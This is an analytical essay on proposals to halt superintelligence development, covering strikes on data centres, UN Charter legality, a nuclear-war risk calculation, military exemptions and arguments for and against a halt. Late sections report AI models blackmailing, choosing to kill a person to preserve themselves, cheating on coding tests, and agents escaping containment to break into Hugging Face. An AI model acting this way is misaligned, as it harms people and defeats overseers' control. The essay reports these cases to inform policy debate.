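These attacks leave little doubt that large data centres are vulnerable. An average data centre covers about 100,000 square feet, and the planners of Stargate UAE originally wanted a campus of ten square miles. Nobody can move such a site out of danger, and replacing one takes a lot of money and labour. A coalition with modern air forces could disable a large cluster once it had found it. Finding smaller clusters may be harder than disabling them.

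Disabling a site might not end an AI project. Most of Amazon's customers resumed work elsewhere from backups or surviving copies. A developer with enough chips at another site could resume training a model in the same way.

The attacks on Yandex also show how hard it would be to spare civilians. Two of its sites combined AI work with everyday cloud services, and the damage affected the whole country. MIRI's plan to concentrate chips in fewer, larger facilities would help inspectors, but it would also mean that a strike on any one facility did more damage, whether it came from the coalition or from an enemy with other motives.

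Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukraine attacked its data centres, so bombing a nuclear power's data centres doesn't automatically start a nuclear war. But the two countries had been fighting since 2022, and Russia had no realistic chance of building superintelligence anyway. A Kremlin-aligned university estimated that Russia was three to five years behind the leaders in AI. The same attack on a nuclear power that was at peace and believed it was about to win the AI race could lead to nuclear retaliation.

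### Would such an attack be lawful?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. The Charter allows two exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and Chapter VII lets the Security Council authorise force against a threat to international peace.

MIRI's Article XII justifies force as self-defence, on the grounds that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party and that the speed and scale of the threat may require a party to act first. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an armed attack that is about to happen, but an airstrike on a data centre under construction would extend the concept much further. The owner may only want to sell software, and MIRI fears an accident that the owner doesn't believe will happen.

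Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor shows that a state has carried out such a strike, but it doesn't seem to provide a legal precedent for one. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. A reader commenting on an online copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* thought Israel was right to bomb the reactor, but that the bombing was unlawful and so could not serve as a legal precedent. The reader also argued that treaties don't normally allow force against a country that hasn't signed them, unless it attacks first.

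Parties to MIRI's draft treaty would have accepted Article XII in advance, which makes force against them somewhat easier to justify. But lawyers dispute whether consent given in a treaty still counts if the government objects when force is about to be used. The TIME essay proposed force against countries outside the agreement, which would not have consented.

Authorisation by the Security Council would be a much firmer basis, because the council can act against a threat to peace before any armed attack. A resolution needs nine of the council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. A halt led by Washington and Beijing would start with the support of two of those five governments. They might well get approval for action against North Korea, but they could not get it for action against Russia, which would veto the resolution.

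The UN Charter also bans threats of force. If an attack would be unlawful, threatening it generally is too, yet Yudkowsky and MIRI want the threat to be public. Governments that truly expected extinction might ignore the law, as governments have done for lesser reasons, but they would then be breaking international rules while asking other countries to obey limits on AI.

### When would force be worth the risk of war?

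Suppose for the moment that the law doesn't settle the matter. Force is then worth its added risk of war only if it removes a greater danger. The comparison depends on the following quantities:

- *d*: the chance that superintelligence, once built, kills everyone
- *r*: how much an attack lowers the chance that anyone builds it
- *w*: the chance of nuclear war that the attack adds
- *E* and *W*: how bad extinction and nuclear war would be

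The attack is worthwhile if *d* × *r* × *E* exceeds *w* × *W*, so the highest acceptable risk of war is

*w* = *d* × *r* × *E*/*W*

Suppose extinction would kill 8 billion people and a nuclear war 4 billion, so *E*/*W* is 2. An attack might lower the chance of superintelligence by 20 percentage points if few others could replace the rogue project, but by only one point if many could. The table gives the highest acceptable risk of nuclear war. "Tenfold" means that extinction counts as ten times worse than its deaths alone.

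| Chance that superintelligence kills everyone | 20 points, deaths alone | 20 points, tenfold | 1 point, deaths alone | 1 point, tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 40% | Any risk | 2% | 20% |
| 10% | 4% | 40% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 4% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

Yudkowsky belongs in the top row. He once told a New York Times reporter that there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him, according to *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (reposted in Currier, 2025). Someone with that belief can accept a 40% risk of nuclear war without valuing future generations at all. Scher and colleagues' weaker premise, a 10% chance of extinction, justifies only a tenth of that risk, or 4%. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might reasonably support attacking a country without nuclear weapons but oppose attacking Russia.

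A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* argued that the whole dispute depends on these probabilities, since nearly everyone would find the proposals deranged if the risk from AI were about 1% and support them if it were above 50%. The probability matters a great deal, but so does what the attack would achieve. If another developer would soon take the target's place, even someone who puts the risk from AI at 99% should accept only a 2% risk of war, counting only deaths. Bombing one site makes sense mainly if development also stops everywhere else.

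Extinction may be worse than the deaths it would cause, because it would also prevent every future generation, while the survivors of a war could rebuild. In the table, counting extinction as ten times worse raises the acceptable risk of war from 4% to 40% for someone who puts the risk from AI at 10%. But the argument doesn't require a multiplier of ten, and with a large enough one, a tiny risk from AI would justify an almost certain nuclear war. Someone who finds that absurd has reason to distrust either the multiplier or any estimate of a tiny risk.

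The multiplier also applies to the war. If one nuclear war in 20 led to extinction, the 40% would fall to about 21%, because the attack would risk the outcome it was meant to prevent.

These figures describe a single attack, but the threat would have to last as long as the halt. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that a nuclear-armed government defies the agreement and the coalition attacks it, and that one such attack in ten leads to nuclear war. The risk of nuclear war is then 0.5% a year, or nearly 10% over 20 years. If a more credible threat cut the chance of defiance to 1% a year, the 20-year risk would be about 2%. If the halt lowered the chance of superintelligence by 50 percentage points, a person who sees a 10% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone could accept a war risk of up to 10%, counting only deaths. For that person, the original threat would be barely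 worth its risk, while the more credible one would clearly be worth it.

The calculation assumes that the target is dangerous. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. An attack on a harmless data centre would add as much risk of war as an attack on a dangerous one, without preventing anything. The case for a strike could therefore depend as much on how often intelligence agencies make such mistakes as on how likely superintelligence is to be lethal.

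### Is it a call for violence?

A new dispute over the airstrike passage began in April 2026. At about 4 a.m. on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and set an exterior gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Authorities accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, then 20, of the attack. Court documents show that he opposed AI and had written about "our impending extinction", according to *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026).

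Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* that gunfire followed within three days of the first attack, but authorities attributed only that first attack to hatred of AI. Altman wrote that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Days before the first attack, someone had fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis council member who supported an unpopular data centre.

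*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes how campaigners against AI came under scrutiny. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international treaty, condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). It said the suspect had joined its public Discord server, an online chat forum, about two years earlier and had posted 34 messages. Shapira, a PauseAI member, recalled that some of the messages hinted at the suspect taking matters into his own hands and that other members firmly rejected the idea, but Shapira did not remember the exact words. In *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, called the attack "utterly indefensible".

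Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, argues that the attack was the predictable result of an ideology that tells people they are certain to die if AI development continues. John Alioto, an AI engineer who debated Shapira, objected instead to the wording of the TIME essay. He called it violent rhetoric that helped create a climate for the attack, although he did not hold campaigners responsible for another person's crime. Shapira remembers the investor Marc Andreessen already seizing on the word "airstrikes" in 2023 as proof that the movement was violent.

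Some evidence supports Tan's charge, since the suspect apparently did fear extinction. But many people have that fear without attacking anyone, and a warning isn't false because one person responded to it by committing a crime. Nothing in the reported court documents connects the attack to the airstrike passage.

Yudkowsky had already responded to criticism of his wording in March 2023, in a note added to the TIME essay. He argued that all law ultimately rests on force and that an honest advocate should admit this. He also thought that threatening force without ever having to use it was not very different morally from using it. But he insisted that lawful force differs from unlawful force, and said that people who ignored the difference might encourage actual terrorism.

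Yudkowsky developed the distinction after the attack on Altman. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he writes that a well-run state's force is predictable and avoidable. People know the rules and are safe if they obey them, an assurance that a man with a firebomb does not offer. Yudkowsky wants Altman to fear nothing except the ordinary enforcement of a law that would forbid everyone to build superintelligence.

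He also argues that private violence wouldn't stop superintelligence. If an attack removed one executive or ruined one company, others would buy the chips and hire the researchers. Only a rule that applied everywhere could work, and no individual can impose one. Violence would also lose the movement public sympathy. This argument is strong because it follows from the same claim about competition that leads supporters to demand a treaty, so someone who accepts that claim can't consistently believe that attacking Altman would help.

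In the comments, one reader objected that states can use force unpredictably too, and that Parliament's war against Charles I was arguably more faithful to the law than the king was. This shows that "state" and "lawful" don't mean the same thing. Another reader suggested that an attacker might hope to frighten other executives rather than to stop AI by removing one. An attacker might reason this way, but fear in one city would not stop developers in every other country.

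The distinction works less well for the airstrike itself. Shapira defends the essay as describing ordinary enforcement of a treaty against those who break it. Alioto replied that this misstates Yudkowsky's position, and he is right, because the essay also covers countries that never joined the treaty. An attack on such a country without the Security Council's approval would probably be unlawful under the UN Charter, so Yudkowsky can't defend it simply as lawful force.

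He can still say that it would be predictable and avoidable. That is true for the government concerned, which would have received a clear warning. But the technicians inside the data centre, and the millions who might die if the target retaliated, would have had no say in whether that government complied.

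## Why should governments and militaries get no exception?

Governments would have to enforce a halt, so it may seem natural to let them keep working on the technology themselves. Police officers carry guns that the public may not, and a few countries keep nuclear weapons while helping to deny them to others. Yudkowsky ruled out any such exemption in the TIME essay. The argument for his rule consists of three claims:

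1. A superintelligence that nobody can control is as dangerous when a government builds it as when a company does.
2. Rivals will suspect a government with an exemption of seeking an advantage, and will refuse to stop.
3. A government could use exempt facilities to hide forbidden training.

Most law on AI makes exceptions for defence and national security. The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company supplies them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defence and lets governments decide whether to apply it to work that protects national security. The AI Act has its exclusion because EU countries keep sole responsibility for their national security, and because its drafters considered international law, which would include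 a treaty like MIRI's, the better place to regulate military AI. Neither the Act's exclusion nor the convention's rests on a finding that military AI is safer.

### Would a government's superintelligence be safer?

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain, argues in PoliticsHome that a country could not possess a superintelligent AI the way it possesses a weapon. The AI would endanger the country that built it as much as any other country. It matters who owns a bomb because a bomb does nothing until someone uses it, but the owner's intentions make no difference if nobody can control the superintelligence.

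This argument assumes that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Someone who thinks enough care would make it safe could reasonably prefer a state project to a private one. A government doesn't have to release a product before its competitors do, and it can probably protect a model from thieves better than a company can. But secrecy also stops outsiders from noticing mistakes. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

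People who mainly fear misuse have less reason to accept the claim. Representative Greg Casar, who introduced an American bill with Senator Sanders, warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", in a statement reprinted by the Orlando Advocate. His wording suggests that some humans may be the right ones to wield it, and most governments would count themselves among them. Someone who fears only misuse could support an exemption for a government they trust, though they would also have to trust its successors.

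Even if governments are more careful than companies, an exemption could simply move the work to them. If American companies had to stop and the Pentagon didn't, the Pentagon could hire their researchers and get their chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that Washington might bring chips into monitored facilities through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes with compensation. Under a treaty with a military exemption, the same power could give the exempt project most of the country's AI hardware. The American companies' work would then continue, merged into one state project.

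### Would rivals accept an exemption?

Governments have sometimes accepted a treaty that gives a few of them special rights. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. The other members give up nuclear weapons and admit inspectors, while the five choose which sites inspectors may visit. In return, the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and all members may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Scher and colleagues count 191 parties to the treaty, so the claim that no country will tolerate an exemption for another is too strong.

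But the treaty did not completely stop the spread of nuclear weapons. India has always called it discriminatory and never joined. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out, North Korea left, and all four now have nuclear weapons. The world has survived nine nuclear-armed states, but Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, so a superintelligence treaty with the NPT's record would have failed. For this reason, the first article of their draft treaty goes further than the NPT's, in which the nuclear powers promise not to help others get the bomb. Parties would also have to prevent superintelligence at home and help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to prevent it elsewhere.

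The inequality in the NPT was also easier to accept because the five already had the weapons. Nobody has superintelligence, so an exemption would give its holder the chance to get it first. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a similar exemption in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks collapsed.

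If only one of China and the United States had an exemption, the other would probably refuse to sign. If both had one, their armed forces could race each other for the same reasons that companies do now. The claim that exemptions destroy trust is therefore much stronger for these two countries than for smaller ones, many of which accepted an inferior position under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

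### What could an exempt facility hide?

The same chips can train a model to sort satellite photographs or a model meant to outthink everyone. A government that wanted to cheat could exceed the draft's compute cap within weeks at one fairly small exempt site. Rivals might measure the site's electricity use, but they could not tell which model the chips were training.

Nuclear inspections already have an exception for military use. A country without nuclear weapons may withdraw uranium from inspection to fuel a military submarine, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear weapons but not naval reactors. Some submarines run on uranium enriched enough for a bomb, and inspectors could lose track of it while the navy has it.

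The Soviet biological weapons programme shows what a government can do when nobody inspects it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 exempts no country, but it lets members keep germs and toxins for protective or peaceful purposes, such as vaccine research, and it provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention, but at about the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that secretly developed weapons. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

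American officials suspected a violation after the Sverdlovsk accident but could not prove it. A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Western governments learned how large the Soviet programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he had believed that the Americans were running a secret programme too. The Americans had given up biological weapons in 1969, but without inspections they had no good way to convince him.

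This ban exempted no country, so the case shows that equal rules on paper aren't enough, and that permission for defensive work can help a country hide its cheating. A secret AI project should be easier to detect because frontier training needs so many chips and so much electricity. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies would reliably notice a large one, but the Soviet programme was also large and stayed hidden, which is a reason to doubt this. They think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build them once they understand what superintelligence could mean for their power.

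The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a better model. It lets each member keep up to a tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection against attack, and inspectors visit the main facility that makes them. A government can therefore do defensive work without a site closed to inspectors. The claim about hidden violations is an argument against uninspected facilities, and it is much weaker against a facility that has special permission but is still inspected.

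### Does MIRI's draft keep to the principle?

The draft's rules on training and chips do not exempt armed forces. Each government promises not to exceed the limits or let anyone in its jurisdiction exceed them. A military cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would go into the same register as a commercial one, with its location and the chips' serial numbers. Good intentions would not excuse a government either, because the draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

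Armed forces could still use existing models and train new ones with less than 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. Above that level, they would face the same inspection of code and data as a company, so the Pentagon would need a Chinese official's signature to train a medium-sized model on American military data. Under the draft, inspectors would have only supervised access and could not take data away, but few defence ministries would accept even this. Most would probably do without new models of that size, a loss their main rivals would share.

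The draft divides control of the system far less equally. The United States and China are the only founding members of the Executive Council. They hold vetoes, appoint and can dismiss the technical body's Director-General, and set the budget. Other governments may join the council's discussions only if the council selects them. France would need American and Chinese approval for a training run above 10²² FLOP but would have no say over an American run.

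The draft therefore falls somewhere between earlier treaties:

| Agreement | May some countries keep what others may not? | Who inspects? |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | Yes, five may keep nuclear weapons | International inspectors, but in the five only where they agree |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Nobody |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No | International inspectors, in every member country |
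| MIRI's draft | No | International, American and Chinese inspectors, but either power can block a challenge inspection |

Scher and colleagues defend the council by arguing that it reflects who holds power over AI and that a small council can adapt the rules quickly. The council could admit more members, and they expect powerful countries to bargain for seats.

MIRI's draft gives the United States and China a veto, which could amount to an exception in another form. Neither power acting alone gets permission to train anything that others may not, but either could weaken enforcement by keeping inspectors out of a suspected site on its own territory. The Baruch Plan would have denied every country a veto over punishment for violations, which was another reason the Soviet Union rejected it, and it is hard to see the United States or China joining MIRI's agreement without one. Each could still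 spy on the other and act on its own evidence, but smaller countries would have to trust the two powers to keep each other honest.

Other countries would have more to fear if the United States and China cooperated. The two powers choose the Director-General of the technical body, which may authorise training runs above the ceiling for activities that the Director-General considers safe. Together they could therefore approve a joint run far above the ceiling without amending the treaty or giving any other country a vote, as long as they did not seek superintelligence. This could become a much larger exception than any the draft grants openly. Requiring a wider vote for every run above the ceiling would close this loophole but slow approvals.

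The exceptions for narrow uses depend on what a model does, not who owns it. Yudkowsky's possible exception for biology came with tests that inspectors could apply, such as whether the training data included text from the internet. Scher and colleagues name safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but let the Director-General decide what else is safe. Such projects might get a presumption of approval if they stay below the ceiling.

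That makes their exception more useful than Yudkowsky's, but also easier to extend to other uses. A model that steers a car has a lot in common with one that steers a military drone, and the draft neither allows nor rules out an exception for the drone. A drone model that stayed narrow would do little to bring superintelligence closer. But each exception gives inspectors another boundary to enforce, which may be why Yudkowsky was willing to drop his.

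### Which exceptions have the best case?

Some people want their own government to build the most advanced AI first. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would eventually run such a project. He argued that a comfortable lead would let the US slow down for safety at the critical moment. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to reach human-level AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

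An exempt national project could also protect a country against cheating by rivals during a halt. Inspectors can never rule out hidden chips, and a country that had kept the rules might be defenceless if a rival secretly built a superintelligence it could control. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a rival's covert project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

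A national superintelligence project meant as insurance against a rival may be more dangerous than the rival. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival will secretly build superintelligence, and a 10% chance that any given superintelligence would kill everyone. Without a national project, the risk of disaster would be 5% even if a rival's success were always as bad as extinction. Completing the project would raise the risk to at least 10%. The project makes sense as insurance only if the rival's success is more likely than a fatal accident at home. Someone who puts the risk of an accident at 1% could therefore favour it.

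A government could not reliably hold its project one step short of superintelligence, ready to finish if necessary, because nobody knows how many steps remain. A rival that discovered the project would also have a good reason to start its own.

A single multinational project has a better case for an exception. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, the only body in the world that would be allowed to develop advanced AI. With no competitors, it would have no reason to cut corners on safety. Staff from rival countries would work together, so no government could easily use the project for its own purposes. Members would share the benefits, which would give them a reason to uphold the ban on everyone else. Researchers could study dangerous behaviour as it appeared and stop when they needed to. If they can solve alignment only by experimenting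 on more capable models, a complete halt might never end, whereas a consortium could make progress.

Such a project would give no country an obvious advantage, and it would not need closed national sites. MIRI still objects that an international team would not know how to build superintelligence safely either. The consortium could also make cheating easier, because its discoveries would be valuable to anyone with hidden chips, and a member might copy a model and leave.

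Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for ending the halt could include a globally monitored development project, along with years of success in alignment research and a consensus that its methods work. Their dispute with supporters of a consortium is therefore partly about whether the project should start before or after alignment is solved. Researchers still can't reliably explain or control existing models, so they have plenty to study without stronger ones. That favours solving alignment first, as MIRI proposes, for the first years of a halt. If work on existing models stopped producing results after a decade, the case for a consortium would be much stronger.

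A narrower exception would cover only defensive and safety research by governments, but most of this work doesn't need one. Criminals and hostile states can already use capable models, and those defending hospitals or power grids may need better ones. Government laboratories also know things about biological and nuclear weapons that companies don't, which helps them test whether a model is dangerous. However, governments could keep using existing models, and the technical body could approve safety evaluations.

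They could not train a more capable general model in order to study or use it. Training the model would itself be the violation, so inspectors could not allow the research while enforcing the ban. This would put defenders at a disadvantage, since an attacker with downloaded parameters and a few hidden chips could keep improving a model illegally. Scher and colleagues doubt that better models would always save the defenders, because AI might learn to attack critical systems before anyone had used AI to secure them all. If governments want an exception for defence, a single inspected facility, like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, would be much safer than a general exemption for the military.

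### Do the American and British bills bind the state?

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill they introduced in September 2026, proposes that no "person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. It doesn't mention federal agencies or the armed forces. American courts ordinarily presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government, so whether the ban would cover the government depends largely on how the bill defines "entity".

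The penalties suggest that the sponsors had companies and individuals in mind. A person could go to prison for up to 20 years, and an organisation would face the "corporate death penalty", which could hardly apply to the Department of Defense. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But American law lets the government make nuclear weapons and forbids private citizens to, and Yudkowsky wanted to avoid that arrangement for AI.

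The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If "entity" doesn't cover the government, the armed forces could continue that development during the pause. Adding a sentence that names federal agencies and the military would make clear that the bill covers them.

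The British bill is clearer. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the campaign group ControlAI drafted it and Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill. In the May 2026 version of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, both the ban on superintelligence and the restrictions on steps towards it bind the Crown, which includes government departments and the armed forces. The drafters had to state this because an Act of Parliament ordinarily binds the Crown only if it does so expressly or by necessary implication.

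The part on enforcement, which contains the penalties, inspection powers and stop-work notices, has no such clause. Inspectors might therefore have no right to enter a Ministry of Defence data centre, even though training a superintelligence there would be illegal. British workplace safety law is similar. Its duties bind the Crown, and officials can prosecute individual Crown employees, but they can't prosecute the Crown itself or serve it with enforcement notices.

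The omission may be deliberate, since ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* says the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped with the drafting. It may also be a slip, since the May version contains others, such as a penalty for an offence under section 13(7), which creates no offence. Either way, the Home Secretary would decide whether to authorise inspections, and would be reluctant to send inspectors to a fellow minister's department.

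ControlAI accepts military use of AI other than superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti calls AI vital for defence and says the group's draft US bill would let other AI development for defence continue. This is consistent with a ban on superintelligence without exceptions, because what is permitted depends on the kind of work, not on who does it.

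Miotti's view that ordinary defence work should continue is harder to reconcile with the British draft, which would make it a crime to work deliberately on making an AI materially better at hacking or developing weapons without meaningful human direction. Intending to produce benefits would be no defence, and this part of the draft binds the Crown. British forces could build AI that helps a human operator break into an enemy's network, but they could not train an AI to do it alone. Many defence officials would consider such training part of ordinary defence work.

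## What are the strongest arguments against a halt, and how do supporters answer?

Opponents of a halt object for different reasons, so an answer that satisfies one may not satisfy another. Some consider the danger from superintelligence small. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, accepts that it might kill everyone but still finds that people alive today could gain by building it fairly soon. Others would welcome a slowdown but fear what governments would have to do to enforce a halt.

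### Is the danger overstated?

The AI pioneer Yann LeCun puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 0%, while Yudkowsky puts it at almost 100%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also lists Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50%, and Altman, Amodei and Musk at roughly 10 to 25%. These are personal judgements, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a probability.

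Part of the spread in estimates of extinction risk comes from multiplying probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction requires four steps: someone builds superintelligence, it pursues its own goals, those goals are incompatible with human survival, and nobody stops it. A person who gives each step a 95% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets an 81% chance of extinction. Someone who gives each step 50% gets 6%, and someone who gives each 15% gets 0.05%.

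People who doubt one step of the argument also tend to doubt others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. A tool has no goals and its owner can switch it off, so experts in the first camp reject most of the argument at once. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Some experts may therefore dismiss the argument that AI would cause extinction without knowing one of its main steps. But the survey doesn't show that learning about this step would change their minds, and some critics know MIRI's case well.

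Three of those critics, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, founded the AI company Mechanize and have a commercial interest in the question. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they complain that nothing an AI does today could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. When a model behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that its developers trained it to seem friendly, so its behaviour is weak evidence of its motives. The Mechanize founders compare this reply to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

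The comparison is only partly fair, because people know a lot about why someone bakes for colleagues, and nobody has repeatedly adjusted the colleague's brain until he seemed kind, as developers do with a model in training. Still, a theory that discounts good behaviour this heavily is hard to test. Reading a model's motives from its parameters would be a better test, but Persuasion reports Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models.

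Yudkowsky and Soares cite bad behaviour by AI models as evidence of alien drives. In tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, and several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that the behaviour is rare and that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are distinctly human. One reader replied that an AI doesn't have to be alien to be dangerous, because a selfish human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too. That seems right, so whether the drives are alien matters less than either side suggests.

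Yudkowsky and Soares also compare training to evolution and expect it to miss its target in the same way. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people ended up with a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues point out that selection acts only on the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns. Training adjusts every parameter of the model directly, so it should shape the model's motives much more precisely. This weakens the analogy considerably. But developers still face the original problem of telling good motives from a good performance, and precise adjustment helps only if they can do that.

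The disagreement that matters most for policy is whether trial and error can make AI safe. Engineers made cars and aeroplanes safe by fixing one version after another, and Barnett and colleagues say that developers are doing the same with AI. GPT-5 follows instructions far better than GPT-1 did, although nobody discovered a general solution to alignment in between. They also expect a long middle stage in which AIs are about as powerful as a company like Microsoft, which is hard to switch off but can't take over the world. That would give people time to notice problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody gets a second try once AI is strong enough to kill everyone.

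The best-known incident of 2026 provides evidence for both sides. In July, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test escaped containment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. Developers already knew that models exploit their tests, and people stopped the agents, much as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But developers can't correct a problem they haven't noticed, and according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI didn't identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Nothing in the incident shows that the agents wanted to hurt anyone, let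 alone that a more capable version would kill everyone.

People disagree about how long the middle stage will last. If it lasts decades, trial and error has a good chance of working. Scher and colleagues fear that once AI systems can do AI research, they could produce a substantially superhuman successor within months or a few years, leaving few versions to learn from. Nobody has observed such a process from beginning to end, so both expectations are guesses.

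Scher and colleagues try to avoid this argument by assuming a 10% chance of extinction. They point out that governments already impose strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They add that a halt would help against mass unemployment, war and the misuse of AI, so people who don't fear an AI takeover could also support it.

The 10% argument is hard for Altman, Amodei and Musk to answer, since their own estimates are at least that high, but it won't persuade LeCun or anyone else who rejects the 10% figure. Regulators also usually respond to danger by requiring safeguards rather than bans. Scher and colleagues accept that bans are rarely the best approach, but they think superintelligence is an exception because no regulator knows which safeguards would work. But their comparison leaves out what people would gain from superintelligence, and Bostrom thinks those gains could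 more than justify the risk.

### How much would delay cost?

About 170,000 people die every day, or some 620 million in ten years. Bostrom argues that an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so many of these people would die because of a halt. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest model has two numbers. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, they could expect another 1,400. Building it immediately, with a probability *x* that it kills everyone, therefore raises life expectancy if

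(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97.1%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33.3%.

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait while researchers reduce the risk. Let *m*₀ be the present death rate (1/40 a year), *m*₁ the death rate after success (1/1,400) and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. His solution implies that people should launch superintelligence as soon as the risk has fallen to

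*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

The reasoning is that each year of waiting carries about a 2.5% chance that a person dies before the benefits arrive, so waiting is worthwhile only while the reduction in risk outweighs that chance. If researchers remove 10% of the remaining risk each year (*r* is about 0.105), people should wait until the risk falls to 19%. If they remove half, people should wait until it falls to about 3%. If they remove only 1%, waiting achieves so little that people should accept a 69% risk.

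Someone who accepts the 10% risk on which Scher and colleagues base their case would therefore launch at once if researchers removed 10% of the remaining risk each year. The next table shows how the best delay at that rate changes with the other assumptions. Bostrom gives the 20% and 99% figures in the first three rows, and the rest follow from his equations.

| Assumption | 10% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 99% initial risk |
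|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | None | 8 months | 16 years |
| Future years count for 3% less each year | None | 2.6 years | 18 years |
| The same, but life becomes twice as good | None | None | 13 years |
| Basic model, but people gain only 20 years of life | 4 years | 11 years | 26 years |
| Basic model, plus a value for future generations | 19 years | 28 years | 47 years |

In the last row, humanity's survival is ten times as valuable as 1,400 years of life for everyone now alive. The calculation assumes that this value doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives and that nothing else wipes out humanity in the meantime. No other change in the table makes nearly as much difference, so Bostrom's preference for short delays depends most on counting only people who already exist.

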